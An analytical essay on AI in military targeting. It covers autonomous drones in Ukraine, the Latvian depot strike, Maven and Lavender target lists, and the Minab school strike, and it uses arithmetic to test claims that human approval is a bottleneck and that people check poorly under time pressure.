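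The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) needs qualifying, because people chose the filling station as the drone's destination. The deaths followed a collision on the way there, so they aren't evidence that the software mistook people for a target. The attack was new in that no operator picked the object to hit. Russian drones had previously used AI mainly to get through jamming on the final approach, and an operator made the final decision to strike, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.

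The evidence for other cases is weaker. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia had spent months on self-targeting trials with another drone, the V2U, which it has used in combat since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found a Jetson Orin, which shows that the V2U could run self-targeting software but not how often it chose a target in combat.

Fedorov, who had by then lost his post as minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He also said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. These are his own statements, not the findings of an outside investigation, and they are hard to reconcile with the CSIS study, which found in March 2025 that no drone in the war was yet truly autonomous. Fedorov may have been describing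 small trials or using "autonomous" more loosely.

Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet, two older weapons, often come up in this debate. The Saker Scout's maker has said that the quadcopter can find and attack targets without an operator, but this is only a claim. The Lancet is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before it dives on a target. Some videos of its attacks show a box following the target, which is good evidence of tracking, but a person may have chosen what to track.

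In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says that existing systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. In October 2025, DroneXL quoted Bondar, who expected AI to support people rather than replace them in the near future. Less than a year later, she called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Both views could be right, because a few experimental drones can select targets while almost all the others still need a pilot.

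### The oil depot in Latvia

On 7 May 2026 two drones hit an oil depot at Rēzekne in Latvia, 40 km from the Russian border. They damaged four empty tanks but injured nobody, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed the drones were Ukrainian and said Russian electronic warfare had diverted them from targets in Russia.

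Spoofing diverts a drone by jamming the real satellite navigation signals and sending false ones. UNIAN's *Українські дрони могли помилково атакувати нафтобазу в Латвії через ШІ* explains that the drone then calculates the wrong position, tries to correct its course and flies somewhere else. Spoofing could explain why the drones were in Latvia, but it less easily explains why both hit the same depot.

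Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne* reports that police opened a criminal investigation into the crash, which passed to the State Security Service. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for uncrewed systems, suggested that the drones' onboard AI was looking for programmed targets and found storage tanks that resembled the ones in Russia. European Pravda's *У Латвії допускають, що "заблукалі" українські дрони влетіли у нафтобазу через ШІ-складову* (2026) presents this as one possible explanation that has not been officially confirmed.

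The known facts about Ukraine's long-range drones fit Kairišs's suggestion but don't confirm it. An industry source told CSIS that some of the drones use basic AI to navigate, and CSIS describes models trained to recognise both terrain and targets. But an operator mostly handled the final approach of the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian refineries. Two drones with the same route and the same false signals might also have ended up in the same place, although they would be unlikely to reach an oil depot by chance.

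If Kairišs is right, people approved an attack on an oil site in Russia, and the software attacked a similar site in a friendly country. A rule forbidding attacks outside Russia might not have prevented this, because a drone that relied on satellite navigation would have applied the rule using a false position.

### Interceptor drones

Speed matters more when one drone has to hit another. Ukraine has adapted FPV drones to ram incoming drones or explode beside them. Brave1 told UNITED24 Media that these interceptors rely on detection tools, targeting systems and skilled pilots.

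Suppose an attack drone flies at 50 metres per second and an interceptor at 80, and the interceptor's camera picks up the drone at 500 metres. If they approach head-on, they meet in less than 4 seconds, and a 2-second signal delay uses up half of that. If the interceptor comes from behind, the pilot has almost 17 seconds. But catching a drone 5 km ahead takes nearly 3 minutes, and in that time the drone flies more than 8 km, perhaps far enough to reach its target.

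This is a reason to automate the steering, but not necessarily the approval. If radar detects the attack drone 15 km away, the drone arrives in about 5 minutes, and an officer has most of that time to approve the interception. Approval is more likely to become the bottleneck when dozens of drones arrive together. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to work without a person approving each interception. Its article argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. Nobody is aboard the incoming drones, so a mistake by an interceptor is less likely to kill someone than a mistake by a Patriot, although falling wreckage is still dangerous.

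Soldiers in a trench have much less time. If they first detect an FPV drone at 300 metres and it flies at 30 metres per second, it reaches them in 10 seconds. The Fourth Law has proposed sentry drones that would watch the sky in front of a trench, take off by themselves and ram the attacker. Speed alone could justify removing human approval in this case, but when CSIS described the sentry drones, they were the last stage of the company's plans and not yet in use.

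### Lost links, scarce operators and the choice of target

Lost communications explain terminal guidance better than the other three pressures described earlier. The software takes over where jamming or terrain usually cuts the link, a problem that fibre-optic cable also addresses. Resilience Media suggests jamming is arguably a bigger reason for automation than the shortage of people.

Once a drone can finish an attack by itself, a jammer that covers only the last 250 metres no longer stops it. The defender has to cut the link earlier, before the pilot has chosen a target. Jamming can then block the choice of target, which gives the attacker a reason to automate that too. This is close to the bottleneck claim, except that the human step fails because the signal is lost, not because people are slow. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that by June 2026 drones in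 Ukraine were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevented direct control. The Molniya fits the same pattern, since a drone without an antenna has no control link to jam. But Russia may have other motives, such as leaving Ukraine no transmissions to trace.

The shortage of operators would create pressure to automate even without jamming. A fibre-optic drone resists jamming but still occupies a pilot for the whole flight. Fedorov's ultimate goal of full autonomy follows more directly from this shortage than from any need to fire faster.

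The volume of targets seems to have mattered less. Avengers, a Ukrainian program that analyses video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and people still validate them. If each check takes 3 minutes, 15 analysts working 40 hours a week could validate them all, though thorough checks might take much longer.

More analysts could relieve that pressure, but not when a drone has lost its link. The CSIS study found that Ukraine's armed forces wanted to automate as much as possible but leave engagement decisions to people. Without a link, people can make those decisions only before the drone takes off. At that point they know the area and the kinds of object it may attack, but not what will be near those objects when it attacks.

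## Machine-made target lists in Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, software took over the last seconds of an attack. The Israeli and American militaries automated much earlier work, finding and proposing targets, which they then hit with ordinary bombs and cruise missiles. A person still has to approve every target, but software can list targets far faster than the people who used to do it by hand.

### From raw data to a proposed target

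The American system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video programme.

It first collects data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* It puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting instantly, the whole job would go about 33 times faster (1 / 0.03, by Amdahl's law), and analysis would take up all the remaining time.

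Image-recognition programs then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). This gap suggests that people should check the boxes, though newer versions of Maven may do better.

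When the target is a person, the software also has to link the records about that person. In Airwars's fictional story, the software connects an intercepted phone to Christo through the phone company's registration data. If someone else is using his phone, every later step attributes the other person's messages to Christo.

Next, a program scores each person by comparing them with known members of the enemy force and counting what they have in common. Christo scores seven out of ten, partly for making six calls to members of the enemy army and three trips past one of its bases. The army using the program decides what score puts someone on the list, and that choice affects the list's accuracy more than one might expect.

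Suppose 500,000 adults live in an area and 10,000 of them are fighters. A program flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, so its list has 9,000 fighters and 4,900 civilians. Civilians make up about 35% of the list, even though the program flags only 1% of them. If the army lowers the program's threshold to get more targets, the program might flag 95% of the fighters and 3% of the civilians. The list gains 500 fighters and 9,800 civilians, and civilians now make up about 61% of it.

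Maven also ranks targets and suggests how to attack them. It compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, lists stockpiles and a weapon's past performance against similar targets as further factors. A user can choose an option, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

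Palantir has also built Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, into its software. When the war with Iran began, Anthropic was in dispute with the US government over military uses of the model. Accounts of Claude's role differ. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarises documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If Claude ranks the targets, it influences which ones staff look at first, a choice they would make themselves if it only summarised documents.

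### The Gospel and Lavender

In 2021 an Israeli officer published a book in English, *The Human-Machine Team*, under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. In a passage reprinted by Progressive Hub, the officer wrote that the technology he described would resolve a "human bottleneck" in both locating new targets and approving them. This is almost exactly the bottleneck claim, and he may have been in a position to act on it. The book is evidence of what he wanted, but it doesn't establish that the army did it.

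Abraham's investigation, for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, according to +972 Magazine. Another system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and links to an article that put Israel's output at 100 targets a day. A program called Where's Daddy? alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list returns home, often to a family.

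The officers said the army allowed general use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, nobody had to examine why the program had chosen a person or look at the raw intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure it was a man, and said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The officers also said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior fighter and, on several occasions, more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander.

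The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. It also said it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike and does not attack when that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

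The two sides agree that the software exists but disagree about how people used it. In November 2023, the military described the Gospel on its own website as a tool that quickly produces recommendations for a human analyst to compare with their own findings. A directive requiring independent checks and one officer's 20 seconds don't show what officers usually did, since busy officers may have skipped the checks and others may have taken longer than 20 seconds.

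Independent confirmation is limited. The Guardian also published the six officers' accounts, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared them, so the two publications are not separate sources. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supports that part of the accounts. Outsiders can't test the error rate or the approval times without the army's records.

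If the 90% figure is right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all the names in about 206 hours. The officer would remove any women listed by mistake, but not male civilians. Spending half an hour on each name would take 18,500 hours, or 23 days for 100 officers working eight hours a day. A thorough check was therefore possible in principle, but much slower.

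### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven.

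Reports differ on how many of those targets the software proposed. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates and an order of importance, while planners prepared for the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says the number was roughly 1,000 on the first day. If the lower figure is right, much of the first day's list probably came from files that people had compiled over many years.

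In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people and matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The cell could be smaller because most of those 2,000 people were no longer needed to collect and pass on information. The exercises don't show how many people the campaign in Iran needed.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Former military leaders told Albergotti that military lawyers also check the standing target list, and that reviewers check the chosen targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

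An article in War on the Rocks divides the first day by 1,000 strikes and gets roughly 86 seconds for each decision. That figure is only the average interval between strikes. If 20 people had reviewed targets in parallel around the clock, each could have spent almost 29 minutes on a target, and reviews done before the war would have added to that time. Over all 38 days, the average interval was a little more than four minutes.

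By July, approval was probably no longer the bottleneck. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites sources who said Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". If so, approving targets faster would have helped little. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

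### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts it at over 170.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Most of what is known therefore comes from anonymous officials, many of whom spoke to Bloomberg News.

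Their accounts agree on the main error. The site had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the American target database still listed it that way. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by about 2017, and that satellite images from 2018 showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. The New York Times found that targeting staff had used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images, unless the staff's images were older or less detailed.

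An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence were ignored, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

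Albergotti's sources blame people, not AI, for the strike. They say the compound was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. They think software that compared old and new images, or even an internet search, might have prevented the strike.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site. The two accounts are compatible if Maven proposed or ranked an entry already in the database. Neither account suggests that software ordered the attack.

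Officials familiar with the inquiry described a less direct role for AI. They said some Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation. Work on target lists that used to take hours took minutes. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams, whose job includes checking whether civilians are present, reviewed the site. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

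Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because staff seem to have relied on Maven for a check that, according to Palantir, it was not meant to make. The Decoder adds that American procedure includes a separate, optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting. It remains unclear whether anyone asked for vetting before the Minab strike.

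A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, had accomplished nothing for human rights. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The attacker must take these precautions whether a person or a program drew up the target list.

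The case resembles the Vincennes's shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988, when the ship's own display showed the airliner's correct altitude. In both cases American forces had information that could have prevented the attack, but it did not reach the person who decided. A new photograph probably would have helped with Minab, but more time to look at the same database entry would not have.

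### Four ways to deal with a long list

Suppose a proper check of one target takes 30 minutes, including a recent satellite image and a search of public records. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours. A headquarters with 20 reviewers on eight-hour shifts can do 160 hours of checking a day, so approval is the bottleneck, and the commander has four options.

| Option | Reviewers | Time per target | Strikes per day | Main cost |
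|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add reviewers | 63 | 30 min | 1,000 | Finding and training them |
| Shorten reviews | 20 | 9.6 min | 1,000 | Slow checks no longer happen |
| Strike less | 20 | 30 min | 320 | Some targets move or fight back |
| Automate some approvals | 20 | 30 min for 320, none for 680 | 1,000 | No person examines most targets |

Adding 43 reviewers seems to cost little compared with 1,000 strikes, but the United States had let the targeting profession shrink. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people to fill the jobs as early as 2017. Cutting the civilian-harm teams further reduced the number of people available for checks.

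The Israeli officer described reviews shortened to 20 seconds, and officials say reviews were also shortened before the attack on Iran. A commander may be tempted to shorten reviews because the harm is hard to see. Headquarters staff notice at once if they fall behind schedule, but they may take days to learn that a building was a school.

A limit of 320 strikes a day would have made little difference over the whole campaign, since the United States averaged 342 a day over 38 days. But surprise matters on the first day, and a mobile missile launcher that survives the morning may have moved by the afternoon. This is a good reason to hit launchers quickly, but a weak reason to rush the review of a building. The United States chose when to start the war, so in this example the same 20 reviewers could have checked 1,000 fixed sites in a little over three days beforehand, then rechecked only those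 that had changed.

Minab differs from missile defence, where the enemy's missile sets the deadline. According to Hindustan Times, officials said the administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. A commander can relax such a deadline, so the pressure on the reviewers came at least partly from their own side.

Neither army is known to have automated approval, and Albergotti found no sign that the US military or Palantir wanted to remove people from the kill chain entirely. But after the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that automatically re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found anomalies. This fits the bottleneck claim well, because software had sped up the listing of targets, human checks had failed to keep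 up, and the response was to automate some of the checking. The stated purpose, however, was to catch errors, not to save time.

Such tools could give people more time where they need it. If the software flags 50 targets out of 1,000, the 20 reviewers can spend more than three hours on each flagged one. The danger is that staff may treat the absence of a warning on the other 950 as proof that those targets are sound. The software would then have in effect approved them, even if an officer still clicks the button. The tools are also limited to the data they can access, so a program without access to the analyst's 2019 note couldn't have used it to flag the school.

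More strikes also mean more mistakes if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 500 is wrong, a force making 100 strikes a day hits a wrong target every five days on average, while one making 1,000 hits two a day. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he thinks cause far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but he concedes that automation could also make deadly errors at scale. Software that allows ten times as many strikes would have to cut the error rate to a tenth to keep the number of mistakes constant. The evidence so far doesn't show such an improvement. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation, found no sign that early American military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

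### Approval in seconds and the checks before it

Twenty seconds can be enough for a narrow question, such as whether a radar antenna in live video is still standing at its recorded location, but it is too short to judge whether a man's phone calls make him a fighter. If the Israeli officer's account is accurate, he may have had the power to refuse, but he learned only each target's sex, which was not enough to determine whether the target was a fighter. His review would therefore fail the working test of meaningful human control, which requires information, time and the power to refuse.

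Defenders of fast approval can reply that the final approval is only one of many human decisions. Analysts may have studied a site for months, lawyers may have examined the file, and another team may have looked at it the day before. An officer relying on this work could responsibly approve a strike in seconds, just as the officer in charge of a ship's automatic gun does most of the thinking before switching it on. The argument is sound if the earlier work was good, and it would be unfair to judge either army only by how long the final approval takes.

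But the earlier checks must concern the target in question, and the random sample that +972's sources described does not meet this condition. If an army checks 300 names and finds 90% correct, it can be fairly confident that between about 87% and 93% of the whole list is correct, but it still doesn't know which of the unchecked names are wrong. A sample can help a commander decide whether to use a program, but it can't replace a review of each person the army is about to bomb.

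Earlier checks also add little if they all depend on the same evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error. All three will miss it in only one case in 125 if they work from separate evidence. But if they all look at one old image that doesn't show the school, the second and third reviews are nearly worthless. Staff had reviewed the building in Minab more than once, so the number of reviews would have been falsely reassuring.

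Even good early work can't settle every question about a strike. The War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical commander whom an army may lawfully kill, but who is in secret ceasefire talks. Whether to strike him depends on how the talks are going that day, which an analyst who built the file months earlier couldn't have known. The people near a target also change from hour to hour. The person who gives final approval is the last one able to take these things into account, and needs enough time to ask about them.

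Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer after a strike. He thought this mattered more than whether a person or a machine had made the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors. He said militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so their suppliers don't provide them. One such feature might simply show the approving officer the date of the newest image of each target.

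## Experiments on human approval at machine speed

Experiments can test two claims about human approval. The first is that people slow a fast system down, and the second is that people check badly when they have to hurry. American military trials have mostly tested the first, while a large survey experiment with civilians bears on the second.

### Soldiers who kept interrupting

In 2020 DARPA and the US Army's System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU) programme was simulating a company of 200 to 300 soldiers reinforced by swarms of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated robots, which could organise themselves, recognise threats and deal with them once they had a mission. An expert on the programme told an Army conference that "the humans constantly want to interrupt" the robots, according to Breaking Defense, which was allowed to cover the event on condition that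 it didn't name the speakers.

Stopping for human approval takes time and requires a working communications link. It can also limit a swarm to tactics its supervisors would have thought of, so the swarm misses those that software finds by trial and error, though most of these don't work.

Breaking Defense doesn't report how many soldiers took part, how often they interrupted or how much time they lost. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human interruption slows down military robots simulations* says the delay was enough to make units lose to companies with less human involvement, but the original report contains no such result and only quotes the expert's prediction that "we're going to lose" if AI has to work at human speed.

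The simulated setting also favoured the robots. Breaking Defense notes that AI could manage such missions only in a radically simplified simulation. If the simulated software always recognised its targets, interrupting it could waste time but never prevent a mistake. The simulations are evidence that soldiers were reluctant to leave the robots alone, but they can't show that this reluctance was wrong.

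### What the Army's clocks measured

In September 2020 the Army tested most of a kill chain with live weapons during Project Convergence, an exercise at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one of the attacks. Satellites photographed the area and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus identified targets and put them on a digital map. Another program, Firestorm, compared the available weapons and recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 km away.

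Army officials claimed to have cut the time between a sensor collecting data and a weapon receiving its order from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the network. Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds* reports that General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said the artillery opened fire "less than 20 seconds" after detection. According to the U.S. Army's own account, Firestorm cut the time needed to get data back to soldiers from almost 20 minutes to 32 seconds.

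A person approved the target in the attack C4ISRNET describes, so a very fast kill chain can include human approval. But 20 seconds leaves little time for checking. Prometheus's accuracy was still improving, and operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm what it had found. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers only 1 km in 20 seconds, so the fastest attacks can't have included this check unless a drone was already nearby. C4ISRNET gives no count of wrong targets. Roque (2020), who watched the demonstration for the defence publication Janes, reports multiple misfires.

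Removing the operators would have saved little time, because the shell took longer to arrive than the Army took to identify the target and send the order. A shell that averages 400 metres per second over the ground needs 100 seconds to travel 40 km. Even if approval had taken all of the 20 seconds before firing, automating it would only have cut the attack from 120 seconds to 100, which is less than the Army would have saved by moving the cannon closer.

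The 18th Airborne Corps has used another series of exercises, Scarlet Dragon, to develop the Maven Smart System. Soldiers practise finding targets, ruling out unlawful ones and assigning the rest to firing units, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. In October 2021 Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, described a test in which software searched 700 square kilometres of imagery and showed analysts where to look. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that precision was 44% for the software alone, about 85% for people alone and over 95% for the two together.

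Precision normally means the share of marked objects that are targets. If O'Callaghan meant that, 56 of every 100 objects the software marked were not targets, and the analysts must have rejected most of those. The test is therefore evidence that people can check a machine's suggestions well when they have time. The work took about an hour, down from more than 320 minutes, and most of the time saved presumably came from the search.

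| Trial | What the organisers timed | Before | After | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2020 | Collecting sensor data to ordering a weapon to fire | 20 min | 20 s | None |
| Scarlet Dragon, 2021 | Finding targets in imagery | Over 320 min | About 60 min | Over 95% with people and software |
| Scarlet Dragon, 2020 to 2024 | Completing a "digital target pass" | 743 min | Under 1 min | None |

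The last row comes from Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, quoted in MeriTalk (2024). A digital target pass sends a potential target from the software to a unit that can attack it. Cogbill did not say how much of the searching and checking his figures included, so the drop from 743 minutes to one doesn't show how much faster people checked.

Some of the delay came from procedure rather than from how fast people think. Cogbill told Defense One (2023) that approval from the Joint Staff, the defence secretary or the president could take days or weeks, and that staff might have to print material in secure locations and prepare slides. A round called Scarlet Dragon Oasis tried to send those leaders data about the target in real time instead. Sending data this way speeds up approval and improves it, because the person deciding has current information about the target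 instead of slides that may be out of date.

Other ways of saving time leave people with less to check. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022), which cites The Economist, satellites in the 2021 exercise sent estimates of a target's location in a compact, machine-readable form instead of the detailed pictures that people look at. The article presents this as a step away from meaningful human control. That depends on whether someone could still call up the pictures before approving an attack, but sending less data makes it easier to approve one without looking at them.

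The Army's ambitions go further than the exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work, the size of Scarlet Dragon's targeting cell, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Whether the decisions were good would have to be measured separately.

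### Battle plans from people and machines

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers spent up to two weeks building AI tools, which officers and other battle managers then tried in simulated combat.

In DASH 1, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI they decided seven times faster, handled twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with human ones. But the staff had already practiced on the first scenario when they used the AI, and the second scenario may have been easier. A fairer design would have had half the staff use the AI first.

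The seven-fold figure includes the work that people still did. By Amdahl's law, a job can become seven times faster only if the steps left unchanged took at most a seventh of the original time. After the speedup, those steps could take up nearly all of the job's time.

In July, DASH 2 compared tools from six companies and one Air Force team with people working without AI. The task was to choose the best weapons for targets already identified. Major General Robert Claude said people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in about 8 seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). By those figures, AI was 120 times faster per set of plans and 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, said it was sixteen times faster, so the Air Force was evidently using more than one measure.

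Claude said some AI plans wouldn't work, for subtle reasons such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Ohlund said the software made about as many errors as people did. Both can be right, since people make unworkable plans too. Captain Steven Mohan, a participant, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

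An operator may not have time to check every suggestion an AI tool makes. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. If 30% of 300 solutions are faulty, 90 are bad, and checking all 300 for 10 seconds each takes 50 minutes. People working alone needed 10 to 16 minutes for the whole task. The tools ranked their solutions, so nobody had to read all 300, but an operator who reads only the top five is relying on the ranking.

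The most impressive result came from DASH 3, in which American, British and Canadian operators worked on longer plans, such as how a bomber might approach a target and what support it would need. People alone took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%, Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

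That comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance. Picking the best of several tools inflates its score, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and every plan had an 85% chance of being valid, the top tool would score about 93% on average. Henley does not give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or who judged them. Simulated weather was also limited, and organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. But weather had caused the kind of error Claude described in DASH 2.

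| Experiment | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Mixed battle problems | Baseline | 7 times faster, similar error rate |
| DASH 2 | Choosing weapons | 3 plans in 16 min | 10 plans in 8 s, some not viable |
| DASH 3 | Longer battle plans | 19 min, 48% valid | Under 1 min, 97% valid for the best tool |

Even with these reservations, 48% is a poor score, and it weakens the assumption that a plan is safer because people wrote it. But it doesn't show that people would have approved the right plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, called some of the AI's output "80% solutions" and used it as a starting point. Someone still had to find the missing 20%, and the Air Force's published times cover writing the plans but not correcting them. Claude expected to need a person in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the plans were viable.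 When a plan takes 8 seconds to write, that check could easily become the slowest step.

### Following bad advice in seven seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how readily people change their minds when a machine disagrees with them. They recruited roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's.

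Participants first practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which some or all of the aircraft's identifying features were obscured. After most answers, they received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

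Participants changed their answers in 23% of all cases, which understates how often they gave way when the advice contradicted them. The advice appears to have been wrong about half the time, so it would have contradicted a participant's first answer in about half the cases. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the advice supported, participants gave way in roughly 46% of disagreements.

Switching isn't always a mistake, though. Participants got an average of 2.65 practice pictures right out of five, barely better than the 2.5 they would get by guessing. If an adviser is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the participant's, someone who is right 53% of the time should switch when they disagree, because the adviser will be right in 89% of disagreements. A trained operator who is right 95% of the time should usually keep their own answer, because the adviser will be right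 in only 32% of disagreements, and routinely switching would be automation bias.

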